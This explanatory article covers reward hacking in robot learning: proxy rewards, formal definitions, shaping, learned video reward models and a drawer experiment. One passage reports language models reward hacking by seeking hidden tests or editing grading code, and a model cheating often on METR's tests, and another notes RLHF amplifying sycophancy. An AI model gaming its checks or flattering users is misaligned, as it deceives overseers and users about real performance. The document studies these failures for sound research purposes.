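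Training runs that differed only in their random starting numbers could produce quite different strategies. The team therefore trained several policies, added random noise to their actions in simulation, and kept the one that still succeeded most often. Success rate under noise correlated well with performance on the real arm, presumably because a strategy that works despite noise does not depend on exact timing or force.

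### Rewarding the result or prescribing the method

Rewarding only the result makes most sense when people do not know the best method. The *AlphaNIST* project page argues that prescribing every movement would require predicting how contacts and obstructions will change, and that a two-fingered gripper may need very different solutions from a human hand. Rewarding intermediate steps (shaping) can also discourage a good solution. For example, a robot rewarded for holding a peg loses points when it puts the peg down to get a better grip.

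A reward for the result is also easier to reuse. Zhang and colleagues point out that designers who use shaping have to check that the shaped reward still corresponds to successful assembly for each new family of parts. The 1-millimetre rule stayed the same for nuts, gears and connectors.

Learning this way takes a great deal of practice. The shared assembly policy reached only 38.6 per cent success with about 1,000 parallel simulations. Designers can make success more common by choosing better starting positions, but they then supply some knowledge of the task, such as what a half-finished assembly looks like.

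The greater risk comes from requirements that designers never write down. An engineer who prescribes a grasp also rules out dragging a part across the board or knocking nearby parts, perhaps without thinking about it. When the robot is rewarded for the result instead, designers have to address each of these behaviours in the success test or with a penalty or limit. These additions can remove good strategies along with bad ones. A rule against dropping parts would protect fragile connectors, but it would also have prevented the robot from dropping the peg to get a better grip.

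## Reward hacking with hand-written rewards

The arm that flipped its Lego brick is a standard example of reward hacking because it scored well without stacking anything. In contrast, dropping a peg to get a better grip still helps a robot put the peg in the hole. The Lego example is also simple enough to test the formal definitions on.

### The brick that turned over

The designers wanted the arm to put a red brick on top of a blue one. The arm earned the grasping reward by turning the red brick over, because the program calculated that reward from the wrong point on the brick. Popov and colleagues mention the flip only in a list of failures they encountered while designing rewards. Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward slightly differently, as the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick.

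When the red brick sits on the blue one, its bottom face is one brick's height above the table. Turning the red brick upside down on the table puts its bottom face on top, at about the same height. The face is then slightly higher than in the stack, because the upside-down brick stands on its studs, while the blue brick's studs fit inside the red one.

An example with invented numbers shows why flipping the brick can earn more reward than stacking it. Suppose the arm earns one point for every step in which the red brick's bottom face is at least a brick's height up and the arm is not touching the brick. An attempt lasts 150 steps, as in the original experiment. Flipping takes 30 steps and works nine times in ten. Stacking takes 90 steps and works half the time for a beginner and every time for an expert. The true reward, which measures what the designers wanted, is one point for every step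 in which the red brick is on the blue one. The reward used in training is a proxy, or stand-in, for the true reward.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Stack half the time (beginner) | 30 | 30 |
| Stack every time (expert) | 60 | 60 |
| Flip nine times in ten | 108 | 0 |

Flipping scores higher because it is quicker, which leaves more steps to collect points. An expert would have to finish stacking within 42 steps to match that score.

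Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the blue brick's top face. The first condition excludes the flip but would still reward the arm for setting the red brick upright on some other object. The second has to cover sideways position as well as height, because the bottom face of a flipped brick is already about level with the top of the blue one. With both conditions, flipping earns nothing and the proxy gives all four policies their true returns.

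### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1$ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and $J_2$ its expected return under the true reward. The proxy is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

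A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The Lego proxy is hackable because switching from the beginner's stacking to flipping raises the proxy return from 30 to 108 and lowers the true return from 30 to 0. Switching from doing nothing to flipping would not be enough to show this, because the true return stays at 0.

This definition describes a pair of rewards, not a particular robot's behaviour, so a proxy counts as hackable even if training would never reach the bad policy.

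Skalse and colleagues proved that very few proxies are safe by this standard. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward gives every policy the same return.

The proof relies on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy does so, with later visits counting for less. These counts are the policy's coordinates in a space, and each reward defines a direction in which its return rises. Suppose the proxy return rises towards the north and the true return towards the north-east. A step slightly north of west then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If training can adjust the policy's action probabilities freely,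 a small step like this is always available, however closely the two rewards agree.

Skalse and colleagues showed that the result holds even if the set includes only policies whose return is within a small margin of the best. It also holds for policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation, because both sets still leave room for small changes to a policy in every direction.

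For a finite set of policies, however, the theorem in the original paper states that if at least two policies behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the points representing the policies do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them correctly, rank them in reverse or tie them, and none of these gives the kind of proxy the theorem describes.

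Even the corrected theorem does not help a designer find the safe proxy. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is safe, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A small change in the rooms' true values can also make a safe proxy hackable. A proxy of one point per room is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

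Restricting what the robot can do may be easier than perfecting the reward. If the arm in the Lego example could not flip the brick, the remaining three policies would rank in the same order under both rewards, and the faulty proxy would do no harm.

The theorem covers only worlds with finitely many situations and actions, so it does not cover a real arm. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict". It gives a good policy with a low proxy score the same weight as a bad policy with a high one, although training is much more likely to find the bad one. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small losses of true reward, or weight each pair of policies by how likely it is to come up in training.

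### Hacking as a broken correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a definition of reward hacking that separates reasonable proxies from hopeless ones. A robot trained on the true reward with its sign reversed would do badly, but few people would call that hacking, because the reversed reward was never a plausible stand-in for the true one. They also wanted a threshold, so that a mediocre policy would not count as hacking.

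They get both from a reference policy, which represents the behaviour designers had in mind when they wrote the reward. A reasonable proxy $\tilde R$ must have a positive correlation with the true reward $R$ over the situations and actions that the reference policy meets:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right] > 0$$

Here $\tilde m$ and $m$ are the average rewards under the reference policy, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of those rewards. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

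One example of reward hacking comes from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with simulated human drivers. The designers want short journeys, but they use average speed as a proxy. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. However, a policy trained on average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps remain stuck.

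In the Lego example, the beginner is a natural reference policy. It has the brick stacked for an average of 30 of the 150 steps, or 20 per cent of the time. If it never flips the brick, the proxy and the true reward agree at every step, so their correlation is 1. If it also accidentally leaves the brick upside down 5 per cent of the time, the correlation is still about 0.87. The proxy looks very good in both cases, but training on it produces the flip. The true return falls from 30 to 0, so the result counts as hacking.

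The answer depends on the reference policy. If that policy does nothing, neither reward varies, so their correlation is undefined, and no policy can have a true return below zero. An untrained arm would be an equally poor reference because it never stacks the bricks.

A policy can also exploit the proxy a good deal without crossing the threshold for hacking. Suppose the reference policy stacks the bricks in only one attempt in ten, for a true return of 6. A policy that tries to flip the brick in four attempts out of five and stacks it in the fifth has a true return of 12. This is higher than the reference policy's return, so the policy is not hacking under this definition, although nearly nine-tenths of its proxy return comes from flipped bricks.

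An advantage of the definition is that it leads to a remedy. The correlation fails when training takes the robot into situations that the reference policy rarely meets, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a policy for going there. They maximise

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1, \qquad \lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

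where $J$ is now an average per step, and $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the shares of time the two policies spend in each situation, taking each action. In the Lego example, take the beginner who sometimes flips the brick by accident as the reference policy, and distinguish only three situations: stacked, flipped and neither. Without the penalty, flipping scores 0.72 per step, expert stacking 0.40 and the beginner 0.25. With it, flipping drops to about 0.05 and expert stacking to 0.29, while the beginner stays at 0.25, so expert stacking comes first.

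The team tested the idea in five simulated environments, none of which had a robot arm. In one, a program gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy put too much weight on saving money. The reference policy had a true reward of about −73,000. Training on the proxy alone lowered that to −599,000, while training with the penalty raised it to −48,000, close to the −43,000 from training on the true reward. The penalty strength was the one that gave the best true reward. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way, and might do worse.

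The penalty has another drawback for robots. If the reference policy never puts a peg down to grasp it again, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is zero in those situations and the penalty is infinite. The penalty would then prevent the regrasping in *AlphaNIST* as firmly as it would prevent flipping the brick, because it discourages unfamiliar behaviour whether that behaviour is a new skill or a new exploit.

### Why shaping can change the best policy

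The flip came from a measurement error, but a shaping reward can change the best policy even when every measurement is correct. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

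In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a bicycle that moves along a short row of positions. It loses one point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. To speed up learning, the designer adds three points for every move to the right. With this bonus, a move right earns two points and a move left loses one, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining a point on each round trip. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same fault in a racing game, where a boat went in circles to keep hitting targets that were meant to guide it along the course.

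The remedy is to take three points away for every move to the left. A round trip then costs two points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general rule behind such potential-based shaping. With $\Phi(s)$ as the potential of situation $s$, the extra reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ must be

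$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole attempt of $T$ steps, the potentials in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that individual steps around a loop can still earn points, but no policy can gain overall by looping.

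Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other shaping reward of this type is certain to preserve the best policy if the designer assumes nothing about the environment's behavior or the task's reward. Another form might be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would have to know something about the task to be sure.

Popov's reward for holding a brick would follow the rule if the designers replaced the 0.25 points per step with a potential of 0.25 for having the brick in the gripper. With $\gamma = 1$, the arm would then receive 0.25 once when it picked the brick up, nothing while it held on, and −0.25 when it let go. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it would lose 0.0025 for each step it held the brick. If time runs out while the arm is holding the brick, the program has to subtract the 0.25. Otherwise, the arm gains by finishing with the brick in its gripper.

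Even the height of the brick's bottom face would be safe to use as a potential alongside a correct reward for stacking. The arm would earn points by flipping the brick, then lose them when the attempt ended. But if that height is the task reward itself, flipping the brick remains the best policy, because potential-based shaping keeps a badly chosen potential from changing the best policy but doesn't correct a task reward that defines success wrongly.

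The rule also concerns the best policy, which may not be the one the robot learns. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that learning speed still depends on the potential. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result that helps explain this. For simple learners that keep a table of estimated values, adding a potential has the same effect as using it to set the table's starting values. A misleading potential is therefore like a bad first guess. The learner can correct it with enough practice, but a training run that stops early may still produce a robot that flips bricks.

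### Whether better optimisers hack more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments on this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated environments: traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained policies on each proxy and measured the true reward. Their main test varied the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

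Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. In the traffic simulator, small networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join, but it also raised the average journey time. Testing only the small networks would have given little warning of this.

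Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of optimising power. In the Atari game, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward, so a policy can get worse while its score barely changes.

More capable agents did not always earn less of the true reward. One Atari proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. The researchers built all nine proxies to be faulty, so a failure rate of five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

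Their results also show that a clear positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards, whether early in training or after it, is weak evidence that the proxy is safe to optimise. In most cases the two rewards were clearly correlated early in training, and hacking happened anyway. After training the correlation was lower but often still high. Pan and colleagues compared total rewards over whole attempts, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compare rewards at single steps, so the figures are not directly comparable.

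The Lego example suggests why the effect of power varies. With the original numbers, flipping is the easiest strategy and earns the most reward, so weak and strong learners would both flip. Suppose instead that a flipped brick earns only half a point per step, for a return of 54. A learner that can stack only half the time earns 30 on average by stacking, so it does better to flip. A learner that can stack every time earns 60, so it does better to stack. In this case, more power prevents the hacking. In the traffic simulator, more power caused the hacking because the loophole was harder to find than the intended behaviour and earned more reward.

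More recent evidence is mixed too, and nearly all of it concerns language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways but not clearly more often. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among GPT models. On the benchmark ImpossibleBench, more capable models also generally hacked more, except among Claude models, but on another benchmark, SpecBench, they hacked less. The evaluator METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run through the same test system.

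We probably can't infer much about robots from these rates. A language model that writes code can look for the hidden tests or edit the program that grades it, while a policy that only sets joint speeds cannot. But one finding in Rogero's review may also apply to robots. In Kunvar Thaman's benchmark, models that do not hack on standard tasks may start to do so on harder versions. Similarly, if flipping earned half a point, the Lego arm would stack while stacking was easy and go back to flipping if the designers made the bricks harder to fit together. Seeing it stack loose bricks would therefore be poor evidence that the same training would produce stacking with tight ones.

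## Reward hacking when a model judges the video

The Lego arm exploited a measurement that a program took from the simulator. A robot whose reward depends on video can instead learn to look as if it has done the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that had to grasp an object while people compared clips of its attempts. The robot learned to hover its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

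People do not score every attempt in this method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. If $\hat r$ is the score the network gives to each step, its predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

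$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum_A \hat r}}{e^{\sum_A \hat r} + e^{\sum_B \hat r}}$$

The policy trains on these scores while people keep comparing its latest attempts. With 700 comparisons per task, this method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks.

In the case of the hovering hand, the reward model may have correctly predicted that people would approve. But a reward model can also be wrong about what people want. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the model captured just part of the true reward in the situations the policy reached later. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never scored, which led to very long rallies.

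### Reward models for many tasks

Robotics teams now want reward models that work on new tasks without new human judgments. A real robot has no simulator to supply the position of every object, so developers have had to mark attempts by hand or write their own rules. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) gives the example of a rule that tracks coloured pixels in part of a camera image to determine whether an object is in place. Such rules are fragile, and each new task needs a new one.

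In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models, networks that handle images and text together, to score how well a robot in a video follows an instruction, from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). Most recordings of robots show successes, so the team created examples of failure by pairing a video with a different instruction that it satisfied only partly or not at all, or by cutting the video short. On 2,831 attempts that people had checked, the larger model was off by an average of 0.67 points, the smallest error of the 22 models they tested.

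They then used it to train a real arm. The arm's success at opening a drawer rose from 10 to 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when a person scored the attempts. Its success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5 to 50 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with a person. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, gave worse results, at 45 per cent for the drawer and 10 per cent for the monkey. It gave one attempt full marks although the robot was apparently still holding the monkey above the towel, much as people had once accepted the hovering hand. It also gave a score of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 to one that opened it.

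In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) wanted their model to learn from failed attempts too. Progress in a successful recording can be labelled as rising from 0 to 1 over time, but it is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt made at each moment. The model therefore also learns to pick in which of two videos the robot better carries out an instruction. They trained it on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. In some pairs, the two videos showed different tasks, and the one that did not match the instruction counted as zero progress.

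A real robot arm's success rate on one task rose from 20 to 85 per cent in under 45 minutes when Robometer provided the reward. It reached 55 per cent with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake.

### The drawer experiment

Before they trust a reward model, developers usually check whether it scores successes above failures and whether the robot's success rate rises during training. Lee and colleagues found some support for the first check. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts correlated at 0.83 with the success of policies trained with it. The second check catches the familiar kind of reward hacking. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated arm on a nut-assembly task with a vision-language model as the reward, the reward kept rising but the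 arm never completed the task.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a case that passes both checks. A simulated arm must open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further and the task fails, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure, meaning the robot performed the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. The team measured both drawers from the simulator's records, which the reward model never receives.

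The experiment began with a diffusion policy, a network that refines random noise over several steps into a short sequence of movements. It had learned from demonstrations, without any reward. In 512 test attempts, it had 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, most of which made little progress. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the network over 5,040 further attempts. The reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated from eight video frames.

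As a control, the team trained the same policy the same way but rewarded it for how far the middle drawer really opened. They also tried RoboReward and a training recipe that Robometer's developers published. The recipe rewards estimated progress at every step and stops once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
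|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Measured drawer opening (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. In the five control runs, the change ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. After three more runs with each reward, the average gap between the groups was 8.3 points, and a gap that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0002). Only the reward differed between the groups, so the reward caused the increase.

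The team next ran some of these policies on a real Franka Research 3 arm with a matching cabinet and no further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 per cent for the initial policy to 24.2 per cent after Robometer training, compared with 10.0 per cent after control training. Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three control policies, so the behaviour does not depend on simulated physics. The size of the effect is less certain, since the 95 per cent interval for the difference in failure rate between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 percentage points.

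Success on the real arm rose from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and to 20.0 per cent with the control. The rise with Robometer is small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence that success and wrong-object failures increase together comes mainly from simulation.

If success is the only thing that matters, the simulated result would not count as reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition, because the trained policy succeeds more often than the initial one. An owner who dislikes having the wrong drawer opened would probably still consider it reward hacking.

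### Why both checks passed

Researchers often use AUROC to test whether a reward model separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1. Robometer scored 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Splitting the failures gives a different picture. Robometer scored 0.914 when Luo and colleagues compared successes with other failures, but only 0.539 when they compared successes with wrong-object failures. The overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

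$$0.850 \approx \frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914$$

Wrong-object failures were 17 per cent of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure. Even if every one of them had scored higher than every success, that figure would still have been about 0.76.

The team also studied a second starting policy, which already had some training with learned rewards. With this policy, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372 over all the attempts collected), and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures. The overall AUROC was still 0.813.

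The check on success rates passed because the new wrong-object failures mostly replaced other kinds of failure. Luo and colleagues ran the second starting policy from the same 512 starting conditions before and after Robometer training. Across five training runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from successes to wrong-object failures. The success rate rose less than in the control runs, but a developer who needs a learned reward usually has no such control to compare with.

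The scores were wrong because they barely depended on which drawer the instruction named. The team rescored 3,584 recorded attempts after changing only the instruction. Under "open the middle drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.68 and wrong-object failures averaged 0.62. Under "open the top drawer", the order should have reversed, but the middle-drawer attempts rose to 0.75 and the others fell to 0.60. Under "pick up the cup", both groups averaged below 0.02. The score therefore depended much more on the kind of action than on its object. RoboReward had a similar fault.

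Both models' training examples included videos that did not match the instruction. But recordings of different tasks usually differ in many ways, so a model can often tell them apart without working out which object the instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which a reward model scores the same attempt differently when the instruction is reworded.

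### Which outcomes training makes more common

A short calculation explains why success and wrong-object failures can grow together. Many training methods reward a policy for its score but penalise it for moving too far from where it started. If $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $\tau$ is one whole attempt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

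The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new policy's mix of attempts differs from the old policy's. The temperature $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A high temperature keeps the policy close to its starting point, so the optimisation is weak.

To find the best policy, multiply the initial probability of each attempt by the exponential of its reward over the temperature:

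$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy.

Now group the attempts by outcome. Let $p_0(c)$ be the initial share of outcome $c$, $\bar r_c$ its average score, and $\bar r$ the average over all attempts. At a high temperature, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the new share is approximately

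$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, even if it scores lower than success. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs. They also show that the size of the change depends on how common the behaviour was at the start. If the initial policy never opens the wrong drawer, reweighting its attempts cannot make it start opening that drawer.

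The table below uses the initial shares from the drawer experiment, with invented scores and a temperature of 1.

| Outcome | Initial share | Invented score | $e^{r}$ | Share × $e^{r}$ | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.8 | 2.226 | 0.383 | 25.4% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.7 | 2.014 | 0.284 | 18.9% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 1.221 | 0.839 | 55.7% |

The average initial score is 0.37, because most attempts fail in other ways and score low. Successes and wrong-object failures both score well above that average, so both become more common. Robometer's real average scores on these attempts had the same pattern, at 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall.

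The result depends on how good the initial policy is. With the same invented scores, suppose it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between the two kinds of failure. The average score is then 0.73, so wrong-object failures, which score 0.7, are below average and become less common. Stronger optimisation can also make them less common. Starting from the shares in the table, they peak at about 29 per cent when the temperature is 0.2, then decline as the average score rises above 0.7.

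That decline happens only if successes score higher. If the scores are swapped, so that wrong-object failures get 0.8 and successes 0.7, a temperature of 1 still raises both, wrong-object failures to 20.9 per cent and successes to 23.1 per cent. But at a temperature of 0.05, wrong-object failures rise to 86 per cent and successes fall to 14 per cent, below their starting point.

Luo and colleagues saw this happen in a smaller experiment with the second starting policy, whose wrong-object failures Robometer did tend to score higher. Training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs, and it settled on the highest-scoring ones. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer who watched the success rate would have noticed the drop.

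### Predicting the result before training

Researchers can test the rule in advance because it requires only the initial policy's attempts. Luo and colleagues tested it on a task in which an arm must place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy usually chose a cube by its position. When the decoy was almost the same red, swapping the cubes hardly changed how often the arm picked the cube at each position. Stacking the decoy therefore took the place of stacking the target, so the team compared the scores of those two outcomes instead of using the average for all attempts.

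Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the arm used. When the decoy was there, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55, so the team predicted that decoy stacks would become more common. They rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts. Training on true success eliminated them.

When the cubes traded places, target stacks scored higher. The team predicted no increase in decoy stacks for this arrangement or for a third, which mixed almost-red and blue decoys. In both, decoy stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero, and task success rose to 84 and 88 per cent respectively.

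In the swapped arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so the simple rule would have wrongly predicted an increase. To choose the right comparison, a developer has to know which outcomes replace each other. Here the team could find out by swapping two cubes, but this may be much harder to determine on a messier task.

The rule predicted the right direction of change in all nine of the team's main studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. It predicted the size of the change less accurately. On the drawer task with Robometer, reweighting the initial attempts predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-object failures, but the measured increase over eight runs was 10.2 points. For another reward, it predicted about twice the increase in success that training achieved. Reweighting can only change how often a policy does things it already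 does, whereas training also produces new behaviour.

Each of the nine studies used a policy trained for only one of two tasks, and both tasks began with low success rates. So the studies do not show how often the problem would occur with a large general-purpose robot model that already does most tasks well. Not every learned reward causes the problem. In the smaller experiment with fixed noise inputs, 11 of 20 training runs clearly increased wrong-object failures, and none of the six drawer runs with a different reward model, LIV, did.

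### Checking and repairing the reward

Developers can use the same rule as a check before training. They run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace, training will probably make them more common. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video. On video of the real arm, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its attempts, so the check would have correctly warned developers there too.

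This check finds only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to label. A hand that hovered in front of the camera would probably be labelled "other failure", and averaging its high score with many low ones would hide it. A strategy that first appears during training would not be in the sample.

Stopping training early does not help much. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points after a quarter of the training. The increases were 2.0 and 3.1 points at the halfway mark, and 3.8 and 8.4 points at the end.

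Gumbsch and colleagues reduced false successes by having a second model rewrite the instruction until the scores matched the labels on a few demonstrations. But the only failures in those demonstrations are the unfinished stages of successful attempts, so none shows a robot acting on the wrong object.

Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, a program moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and renders the video frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the instruction was to open the middle drawer and the arm opened only the upper one, the new frames show the upper drawer back at its starting position and the middle drawer still closed, so there is little to reward. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the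 average for successes fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

Training on the new scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as the control. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real arm, the policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies. Success rates were about the same. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not prevent the problem, so the improvement came from moving them back.

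A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. The arm nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, so the rule removed the reward for nearly all of them. After training with this rule, the arm succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

The repair requires a program that can move objects back and render the scene again, so it cannot be used when training directly on a real robot unless someone can edit the video convincingly. It also hides side effects. If the arm knocks over a vase while opening the middle drawer, the program stands the vase up again before Robometer scores the attempt. An instruction such as "clear the table" would be even harder to handle, because it does not name the objects the robot is supposed to move.

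## Simulator exploitation

A robot exploits its simulator when it scores well by relying on physical effects that exist only in the simulation. Such a robot can fail in reality even when its reward is correct. Suppose designers reward a simulated swimmer for its speed through the water. They want speed, and the program measures it correctly, but the swimmer may get its speed from a force that real water would not supply.

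Correcting the physics without changing the reward would remove the advantage gained from simulator exploitation, but not from reward hacking. The Lego arm could flip a real brick and still earn the faulty reward, so the flip is reward hacking. The swimmer would slow down because it relies on a free push from the simulator's faulty physics. The two problems need different fixes. A better reward would have prevented the flip, but any reasonable reward for speed would still have favored the swimmer's free push.

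### How a simulator can create energy

The simplest way to move a simulation forward in time is Euler's method. At each step of length $h$, the program takes the current speed and the current force and treats both as constant until the next step. For a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, with $x$ the stretch and $v$ the speed, this gives

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{k/m}$$

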